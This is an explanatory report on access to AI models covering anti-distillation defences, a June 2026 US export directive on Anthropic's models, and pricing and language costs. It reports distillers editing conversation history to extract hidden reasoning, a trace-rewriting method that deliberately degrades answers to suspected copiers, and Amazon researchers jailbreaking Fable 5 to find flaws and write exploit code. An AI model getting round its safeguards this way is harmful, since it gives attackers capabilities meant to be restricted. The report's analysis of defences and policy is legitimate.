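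**Detection across accounts** means looking for patterns that no single account reveals. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, and the US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. But a researcher running a large benchmark may also send thousands of similar prompts about one skill from a new account, and a start-up's usage may jump on the day it launches a product. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters often used those routes. Many honest users of these schemes cannot afford the alternatives.

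This kind of detection needs logs, so it conflicts with zero data retention. It also works better if companies share information about suspicious accounts, but then a customer wrongly flagged by one provider could also come under suspicion at another.

**Withholding a model's reasoning** makes its answers less useful for training other models. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on a test in which Anthropic trained student models on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries therefore reduce what a distiller gains, but the student still does well, partly because of abilities it already had. Honest users also lose a way to find out where an answer went wrong, and researchers who study how models reason lose their data.

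Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from editing the conversation history of its newest models, because distillers were using edits to extract hidden reasoning. Some developers had to rewrite their software. A classifier blocks other extraction attempts, and it mistakenly blocks fewer than 1,000 of every million harmless requests (0.1%). Since September 24, customers have had to pay for requests that such a classifier blocks. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but some honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

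**Altering answers** goes further, and the US agencies recommend that companies do this subtly with suspected distillers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests one version, in which software rewrites a model's reasoning so that student models trained on it learn badly. This reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger losses for stronger students. The paper describes the best earlier methods as impractical because they also made the teacher model significantly worse.

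The main problem with altering answers is that it can harm customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. A customer who is refused knows it and can appeal, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may unknowingly put it into a product or a scientific paper. Providers should therefore be much more certain before altering answers than before refusing a request or summarising the reasoning.

**Regional blocks** exclude whole groups regardless of what their members do. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The laboratories it accused of copying Claude still got access through proxies, while a Chinese student who follows the rules can't use it. Regional restrictions are also one reason people turn to shadow APIs.

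Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the newer measures together cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. 许 adds that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and gave up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens of traffic. At Claude Fable 5.1's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $10 million as input or $50 million as output.

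The estimate is early and comes from the company that designed the defences. It may also miss collection that Anthropic has not detected. Distillers can move to a provider with weaker protection, so a 90% cut at one company does not mean rival developers get 90% less training data overall.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Chinese models have trailed the leading US models by about seven months on average since 2023, according to the online forum Just Security. Researchers usually measure such a lag by counting the months between when the leading model first reached a certain score on a set of tests and when a follower matched it.

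This figure compares countries, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between hosted and open-weight models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese company can keep its best model on its own servers, which would make the open-weight lag longer than this figure. The figure is also an average since 2023, so it may be out of date if distillation has recently sped up or slowed down.

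An open-weight model can match a closed model's benchmark score without matching all its skills. Distillers concentrate on coding, reasoning and tool use, so open-weight models may catch up faster in those areas than in ones nobody has tried to copy. In cybersecurity, Claude Mythos Preview's lead was clearer at writing exploits than at finding flaws, some of which small open models could already recognise. A restriction could therefore do almost nothing to stop attackers finding flaws but still be worthwhile for limiting their ability to write exploits.

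A provider deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know when an open-weight model will be able to do the particular dangerous task. Anthropic forecast that other companies would have models comparable to Mythos in 6 to 12 months, but those models might not be open-weight.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a provider lets only vetted defenders use a model that finds software flaws, and an open-weight model matches it after six months. If the defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶) by the time the open-weight model makes the restriction ineffective.

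The result depends on both the length of the delay and the speed of repair:

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Fixed after 3 months | Fixed after 6 months | Fixed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 93% |

If distillation shortened the delay from six months to three, the defenders would fix 27% of the flaws instead of 47%. This is the best safety argument for protecting a restricted model against copying. Anthropic makes a version of it, saying that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models, and that distilled models tend to lack equally strong safeguards.

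The table also shows that doubling the speed of repair helps about as much as doubling the delay. A provider has little control over when an open-weight model will catch up, but it can pay for people to check and patch flaws. By June, checking and patching had become the bottleneck for Anthropic's partners.

The example overstates the benefit of the restriction in some ways. It ignores new flaws and counts a flaw as fixed even though many users may not have installed the patch. An attacker may also need only one of the 53% of flaws that remain. But sensible defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first, so they could remove more than 47% of the danger in six months.

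One reading of these numbers is that access control provides a useful delay. Fixing nearly half of the flaws before attackers get the same tool would prevent a great deal of harm, even if the restriction eventually fails. CNAS argues that delay is more valuable now because AI has begun to help develop its successors, so a developer that copies a strong model today may be able to use it to build the next one faster.

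On the other reading, access control mainly protects revenue. The terms against training competing models cover customer service dialogue as well as cyberattacks, and a cheap rival threatens a provider's income whether or not it is dangerous. A defender who fails an identity check, or lives in a country the provider doesn't serve, can download a somewhat weaker open-weight model instead, and the provider loses both the payment and the chance to notice misuse. Skilled attackers can do the same, so after the six months the restriction mostly inconveniences people who would have followed the rules.

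Anthropic's recent conduct fits both readings. It turned away paying distillers, which cost it money immediately but may protect much larger sales later. It has also opened its latest Mythos model to individuals who pass its checks, as one would expect if the original restriction was meant to be temporary. The case for buying time is strongest when a provider restricts a specific dangerous skill, helps defenders use the delay, and loosens the restriction once an open-weight model can do the same thing. The case is much weaker for a general ban on learning from a model's answers, because most of those answers would not help anyone carry out an attack.

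## Government limits on who may use a model

Many people buy access from unofficial resellers because a provider doesn't serve their country or their employer. Providers set most of these limits themselves, but governments can impose their own. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, and for two weeks no customer anywhere could use either.

### Country lists and ownership rules

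OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API. Mainland China and Russia are not on it. OpenAI may block or suspend accounts that connect from places outside the list, and in July 2024 it took extra steps to block API traffic from those places.

Anthropic has a similar list, and in September 2025 it also barred companies from using Claude if businesses headquartered in an unsupported region, such as China, own more than half of them, directly or through other companies. Anthropic argued that the law in such places can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever their offices are. It also worried that these companies would use foreign subsidiaries to access Claude for distillation.

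A software firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Shanghai company cannot use Claude, even if all its staff are Singaporean. The firm could qualify if the Shanghai company cut its stake to 40% and no other Chinese business held shares. A Chinese citizen at a French bank in Paris can use Claude at work, because the rule depends on who owns the employer, not on the user's nationality.

A provider can use internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards to estimate where its users are, although a reseller can disguise all three. Ownership is harder to check because a private company may not publish its shareholders, and its owners can hold their shares through a chain of other firms. The rule therefore probably works best against large, well-known groups.

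A government may think a provider is too lax about who may use its model. US officials worried that Anthropic had given its Mythos model to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

### The June 2026 directive

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Agencies had 60 days to design a framework under which a developer could:

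- ask whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive told US officials about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

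On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The restriction covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carried Bloomberg's account.

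The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It turned off both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card do not show citizenship, and checking passports would have been a huge job for a model that, by Anthropic's account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The rule would also have been difficult to apply to business customers. If an American bank used Fable 5 through the API, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each employee behind the bank's requests.

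Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the decision on June 18. Their questions included whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested those models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

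Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on June 26 with a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the safer model, so an American working alone still could not use it, even though a French engineer at a company on the list could now use Mythos 5.

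On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of customers. The government had asked for the limited release, and OpenAI had told officials who was taking part, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The Associated Press put the number of customers at about 20 in a report published by ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The government approved them one at a time, The Next Web (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI was not under an export order, but it agreed to the limited release because it thought this was the best way to get permission for a wider one within weeks.

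Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for many of its partners, including those abroad.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for future releases. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the June 12 order.

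### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. Commerce often uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, such letters were familiar, but nobody had seen one this broad.

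Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

The power over military intelligence is a poor fit for a worldwide ban because it concerns countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter applied equally to a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The power over emerging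 technologies has a procedural difficulty, since the statute provides for consultation between agencies and public notice. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process.

Commerce also had to show that using a model counts as an export. Under American law, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, even if it happens inside the United States. Whether this rule applies to an AI model depends on what the government is trying to control.

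The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as controlled technology, but API users never receive them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who could fix the safeguards.

**The model's answers** could count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this reading arguable. It would cover working attack code but not a contract summary. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not single out any type of answer.

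Anthropic cut off **access to the running model**, and Commerce's own record is against treating that access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that a customer who uses software on a remote server, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, has not received an export. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the department's website in June. In a 2016 rule, Commerce also explained that having only potential access to a technology does not amount to receiving it.

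Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that distillation probably doesn't turn a chat with Claude into a deemed export. Commerce could reply that access to a model is different because distillation lets users copy some of its abilities, but ordinary software can also be partly reconstructed. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. The regulations exclude object code from the rule on deemed exports, even though someone who has it can, with a lot of work, reconstruct some of the source code.

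Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. That argument looks weaker, because the public had used Fable 5 without ever receiving a copy. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, which Reddie notes have so far avoided export restrictions.

The letter may not have covered remote use. Lutnick defined the restricted activity partly as "the sending or taking of the model out of the United States". The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, finds it unclear whether this includes using the model through a website while the weights stay in place. Anthropic assumed that it did. The company had 90 minutes to decide and faced possible criminal penalties, so it had little reason to test a narrower reading.

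Congress has been considering whether to give Commerce this power explicitly. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let Commerce regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce lacks this power now. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

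The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips they are not allowed to buy. The House version is broad enough that it appears to cover chat apps and APIs too. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is much narrower and would expire after ten years. For example, Commerce could regulate the rental if a laboratory in Shenzhen rented bare servers with restricted chips to train a dangerous model. The Senate version would not apply if the laboratory instead used a cloud company's managed training service, a gap that IAPS wants to close, or if it sent questions to Claude.

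On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to install a restricted model on a server in Brazil, but not to let Brazilians use the same model on a server in China. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases.

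| Measure | Whose access it restricts | Does it cover use by chat or API? |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's June 12 letter | All foreign nationals, anywhere | Anthropic thought so, but the wording is unclear |
| House bill | Foreign persons whom Commerce chooses to regulate | Apparently yes |
| Senate bill | Governments, companies and people under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | No, only rented computing infrastructure |
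| China's draft controls | Foreign recipients of the listed technologies | No |

China's approach lets its companies sell access abroad while the government keeps some control over where the models themselves go. This approach does little to stop a foreign criminal from using a dangerous Chinese model unless the company running it refuses the request. The June letter tried to prevent such misuse, but to do so it had to treat an ordinary customer as the recipient of an export.

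On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

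### Was the government right to intervene?

The security case for intervening is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. If somebody could fully bypass Fable 5's safeguards, anyone with a subscription might get the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. A government that waited for proof of an attack would be too late to prevent it, and access to a hosted model can be restored once the problem is fixed.

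David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly argued the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the export control as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

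Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an attack. If a Chinese model could already do both, keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 would not have kept these capabilities from China.

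This is strong evidence against the justification for the order, although it comes from the company that wanted the order lifted. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not share. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

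The comparison shows that other models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, but not whether they could match what a more persistent attacker might have got with the same technique. Officials may also have had evidence they did not disclose. If so, they could have shown it to Anthropic, which needed to know about the problem to fix it.

Anthropic's broader objection was about the standard. It believes that no provider can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the government could recall every leading model on the market. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since started work on a way to score how serious a jailbreak is, based on four questions:

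- How much does it add to what an attacker can do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can other people find it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first question. A method that reliably unlocked Mythos's full abilities would score high on the first two questions and give the government a much better reason to act within hours.

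OpenAI made a different complaint, writing that government approval of early customers should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Semafor reported that European officials also resented depending on decisions in Washington. A hospital in Germany, for example, could lose a security tool because of a dispute between an American company and its government.

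Some people suspected a political motive because the Pentagon was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The government also reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on rival models with similar abilities. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol, though it made this request before the launch and gave OpenAI a chance to negotiate. Anthropic received its order after its model had launched.

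A government needs a way to stop the release of a dangerous model, and Anthropic agrees in principle. But the public evidence for this order was weak, and nationality was a bad way to decide who could use the models. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while excluding a British hospital's security team. The new safeguards also have a lasting drawback, because the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

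### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The order of June 2 left federal agencies to work out the details of the voluntary framework by August 1. In July, before the framework was ready, news outlets reported that the White House was choosing which companies got early access to new models. The White House denied this. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, and the criteria for a trusted partner remain unclear.

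This secrecy matters most to organisations that are not already well known in Washington. A large bank can ask its lobbyists how to get on the list, but a rural hospital or a small security firm does not know what evidence it needs, who decides, or how to challenge a refusal. The secrecy also makes it hard to check whether officials favour political allies or companies they have heard of. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish at least some of the requirements for their own vetted access schemes.

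The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published the exact cyber tests it uses, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which skills officials fear most. But it could still publish what kinds of organisation can apply and how long a decision takes.

The framework reportedly exempts open models. An open-weight model would be hard to confine to trusted partners before a wider release, and a strict rule could burden small research groups. But nobody can recall open weights after release, whereas a provider can withdraw the models that the government does review. The case for review before release is therefore stronger for open models, at least once they reach a dangerous level of capability.

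The framework also depends on developers agreeing to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that a major developer could decline, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers.

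In practice, a leading American company may find it difficult to decline. Spencer Fane argues that the June 12 letter made the voluntary scheme coercive, because a company that refuses to cooperate now knows that the government might use export law against it. OpenAI's behaviour partly supports this, since it restricted its own launch at the government's request while publicly objecting to the process. But it may also have cooperated because, as it said at the time, it wanted to help design the permanent system.

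The government now regularly helps at least one company, Anthropic, review applicants for Specialized Access, the tier for critical systems such as power grids. This role is much narrower than deciding which foreigners may use a general chatbot, and officials probably know more than Anthropic about who runs a power grid. Applicants would still benefit from knowing whether the company or the government refused them.

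### When a provider restricts a government

A provider can also limit how a government uses its models. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Pentagon cited national security.

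The Pentagon reasonably worries about depending on a private company's rules. Elected governments are supposed to decide how the armed forces operate, within the law, and most voters have never had a say in Anthropic's terms of use. A provider that hosts a model can also change those terms or withdraw the service, possibly while soldiers are relying on it. This worry will grow if the military uses more hosted models. On June 5, Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced ones broadly available to their staff.

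However, the Pentagon can address that worry by choosing another supplier or negotiating a contract that guarantees continued service. It does not need to label the company a security risk, which can also cost the company business with other customers. Anthropic's two restrictions were known in advance and covered particular uses, so they were not evidence that its software was unsafe for other uses. If companies expect this kind of punishment, they may stop setting limits on government customers, even where the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons is unclear.

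Anthropic challenged the government in federal courts in Washington and California, and both cases were still under way in late June, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Rozenshtein called the label legally dubious but thought the export order at least had a plausible legal framework. During the litigation, Lutnick's June 26 letter cleared Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to other parts of the government.

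## Setting prices, usage limits and language coverage

Some people may be unable to afford a model even if no provider or government bars them from using it. Prices and usage limits determine which model customers get and how much they can use it. They matter even more to firms that build products on an API, because the provider can also compete with them.

### How people pay

Besides free plans, flat subscriptions and metered tokens, large organisations can negotiate their own contracts. OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* describes ChatGPT Enterprise agreements that bill usage in dollars at the customer's contract rates.

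Whether API access or a subscription is cheaper depends on how much someone uses the model. At Claude Fable 5.1's API prices, summarising a 20,000-token contract costs 25 cents, so a person who summarises one a week would pay about $1 a month. A $20 monthly subscription to a similar model would save money only for someone who summarised more than 80 such contracts a month, and only if its limits allowed that many.

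A flat fee makes the customer's bill predictable, but the provider loses money on people who use the model heavily, so it limits usage. When the provider charges per token, the customer bears the risk of heavy use, and a faulty program that repeats the same request all night can run up a large bill.

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. By August they were earning $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which says they help to keep a free plan available. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, so they earned less than $1 a year per user, compared with $240 from a subscriber to the $20-a-month plan. The average is higher among users who see the advertisements. 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026) reports that the advertisements appear only on the two cheapest plans and, even after an expansion in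 October, in only 89 countries.

Such a small income per user can cover a cheap model much more easily than an expensive one. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* lists the prices for using ChatGPT inside programs such as Excel. GPT-6 Astra costs 250 credits per million input tokens, 50 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free users get.

### What each ChatGPT plan includes

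OpenAI offered these options in early December 2026:

| Plan | Monthly price | Models | Dots, OpenAI's personal agents | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna in chat | No | Yes, in many countries |
| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna in chat | No | Yes, in many countries |
| Plus | $20 | A stronger chat model, and GPT-6 Astra for office and programming tasks | Yes | No |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Also GPT-6 Pro in chat | Yes | No |
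| Business | $20 to $125 per person | Also GPT-6 Pro in chat | Yes | No |
| Enterprise | By contract | Also GPT-6 Pro in chat, if the employer allows it | Yes | No |
| API | By the token | The customer chooses | No; developers build their own agents | No |

The Go price comes from Toolradar, a site that checked OpenAI's pricing page in September. It advises against buying Go to get a better model. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, the plan raises the limits on images, files and data analysis, and gives ChatGPT a longer memory. Go's reasoning mode also runs on Luna.

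ChatGPT Plus has a better model but limits its use. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna. These figures are for ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for office tasks and programming. Someone with demanding tasks might average only one Astra message an hour. Once they reach the limit, they can wait, switch to a cheaper model or buy credits.

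A provider can change the usage limits on a flat-rate plan without changing its price. In August, OpenAI restored the five-hour limit on Plus after several weeks with only a weekly one, 9to5Mac reported. In September, it told some subscribers to the $200 plan that it would reduce their allowance. It later cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowance of subscribers who had the lower allowance, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

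Employers get some protections that individuals have to arrange for themselves. For example, OpenAI does not train on Business customers' data by default, but it may train on Plus subscribers' conversations unless they opt out.

Students who use a cheaper model can get noticeably worse tutoring. *FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) compared tutoring by GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 50 invented school questions. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 scored 4.87 and Qwen3-8B scored 4.40. The gap was wider for scaffolding (guiding students through a problem without giving away the answer), where GPT-5 scored 4.64 and Qwen3-8B scored 3.64.

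Xu then tested a system that used the small model first, had it revise weak answers, and sent only the hardest questions to GPT-5. It scored 4.76 at an estimated 28% of the cost of using GPT-5 for every question. GPT-5 graded its own answers, but another model ranked the systems in the same order. The test measured the quality of the answers, not how much anyone learned, but it suggests that a school could get most of the benefit of an expensive model by using it for about one question in five.

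### How Dots reached the $20 plan

Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things, using the accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying at least $100 a month. On December 2 it added them to Plus and first made them available in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

The main reason for the delay was cost, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had said offering Dots widely would require a breakthrough in efficiency. In November, OpenAI began sending some of Dots' tasks to cheaper models. By OpenAI's own measure, the new GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks. OpenAI also said it had used the time to make Dots more reliable with help from its keenest users, which is sensible because Dots can spend people's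 money.

Free and Go users still do not have Dots after two months, though that is a short wait. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user has just bought and, with the user's approval, requests a refund. That refund would pay for 15 months of Plus, and households that cannot afford the subscription probably need the money more than those that can.

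### The same price on different incomes

A $20 plan takes 0.4% of a monthly income of $5,000 and 10% of an income of $200. The other plans show the same 25-fold difference:

| Monthly price | Share of a $5,000 income | Share of a $200 income |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.16% | 4% |
| $20 | 0.4% | 10% |
| $100 | 2% | 50% |
| $500 | 10% | 250% |

For someone who earns $200 a month, Plus takes as large a share of income as the $500 plan does for someone who earns $5,000. The poorer person may also face exchange costs, because OpenAI charges for Go in dollars in most countries. If the local currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the plan costs 25% more in local money.

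### Why some languages cost more

A tokeniser is the program that divides text into tokens. If its developers build it mainly from English text, it will usually treat a common English word as one token but may split a word in another language into several. The number of tokens therefore depends on both the tokeniser and the language (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026, *Position*).

Suppose a text takes 500 tokens in English and 1,500 in another language. Sending it to Claude Fable 5.1 costs 0.5 cents in English and 1.5 cents in the other language. An answer of the same length adds 2.5 cents in English and 7.5 cents in the other language. The total for the same information is 3 cents in English and 9 cents in the other language.

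The text also fills three times as much of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A window of 200,000 tokens holds 400 such texts in English but only 133 in the other language. The model takes about three times as long to write an answer in that language, because it produces one token at a time. With a flat subscription, the price stays the same, but longer inputs use up the user's allowance faster.

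Differences in language and income can compound. Someone who earns $200 a month and writes in the more expensive language would spend 75 times as large a share of their income on this text as an English speaker who earns $5,000 a month.

The gap used to be much bigger for some languages. In 2023, Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer tokenisers have reduced the difference. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, its new tokeniser cut a sample sentence in Gujarati from 145 tokens to 33, and the English version from 27 to 24. This reduced the ratio of Gujarati to English tokens from more than five to about 1.4.

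Old ratios can therefore exaggerate the problem. A buyer should count how many tokens the model it plans to buy uses for typical texts in each of its customers' languages. It should also check the answers, because a model can process a language cheaply and still write it badly.

### Depending on a supplier

A firm that builds on an API has to accept the provider's prices and rules, which can change after the firm has designed its product. In September, Anthropic decided to charge for requests blocked by its anti-distillation classifiers, which raised some customers' costs without changing the price per token.

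A firm can also lose access with little warning. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said the company got less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A year later, Legion LegalTech lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of the US export order, which was unrelated to the firm's conduct.

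The provider may also sell a competing product at a price a start-up can't match. Suppose a coding assistant's average customer uses $30 of tokens a month at API prices. A start-up that charges $20 a month loses an average of $10 per customer. If the provider can supply the same tokens for $12, it makes $8 at the same price. The start-up could find customers who use the tool less or use fewer tokens per task, but it can't reduce the provider's profit on each token it buys.

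Coding tools are the clearest current example of a provider competing with its own API customers. Besanson reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code had 54% of the market for AI programming tools. Its competitors included Cursor, Windsurf and Replit, which all built on Anthropic's API. There was no public evidence that Anthropic gave its own tool better service. However, a provider learns from API traffic which kinds of product are growing, which could help it decide what to build next.

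OpenAI offers developers partial relief from token prices. *What is ChatGPT Plus?* explains that subscribers can let participating tools use their Plus allowance, so the tool's maker does not have to pay for those tokens. This helps small developers but makes them more dependent on OpenAI, which decides which tools are eligible.

Firms can protect themselves by making it easy to switch providers. Some software can send the same request to several providers' models, and a firm that regularly tests a second model can move to it in an emergency. Microsoft, which had relied on OpenAI, added Claude to its Copilot products. Switching is harder for a small firm that has fine-tuned one model or designed its product around features that other models lack.

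### A model of the incentives

Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck* uses game theory to work out when a provider profits from treating competitors worse. In the paper's model, one provider sells API access to several identical developers and also has its own app. Consumers choose among the apps by price and quality. An app's quality depends on its maker's effort and on the service it gets from the provider, such as response speed.

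The provider chooses how good a service to give its own app and the others. The most profitable gap between the two is:

gap = (1/γ) × [α × m × S × (1 − S + s) − p × ρ × η / q]

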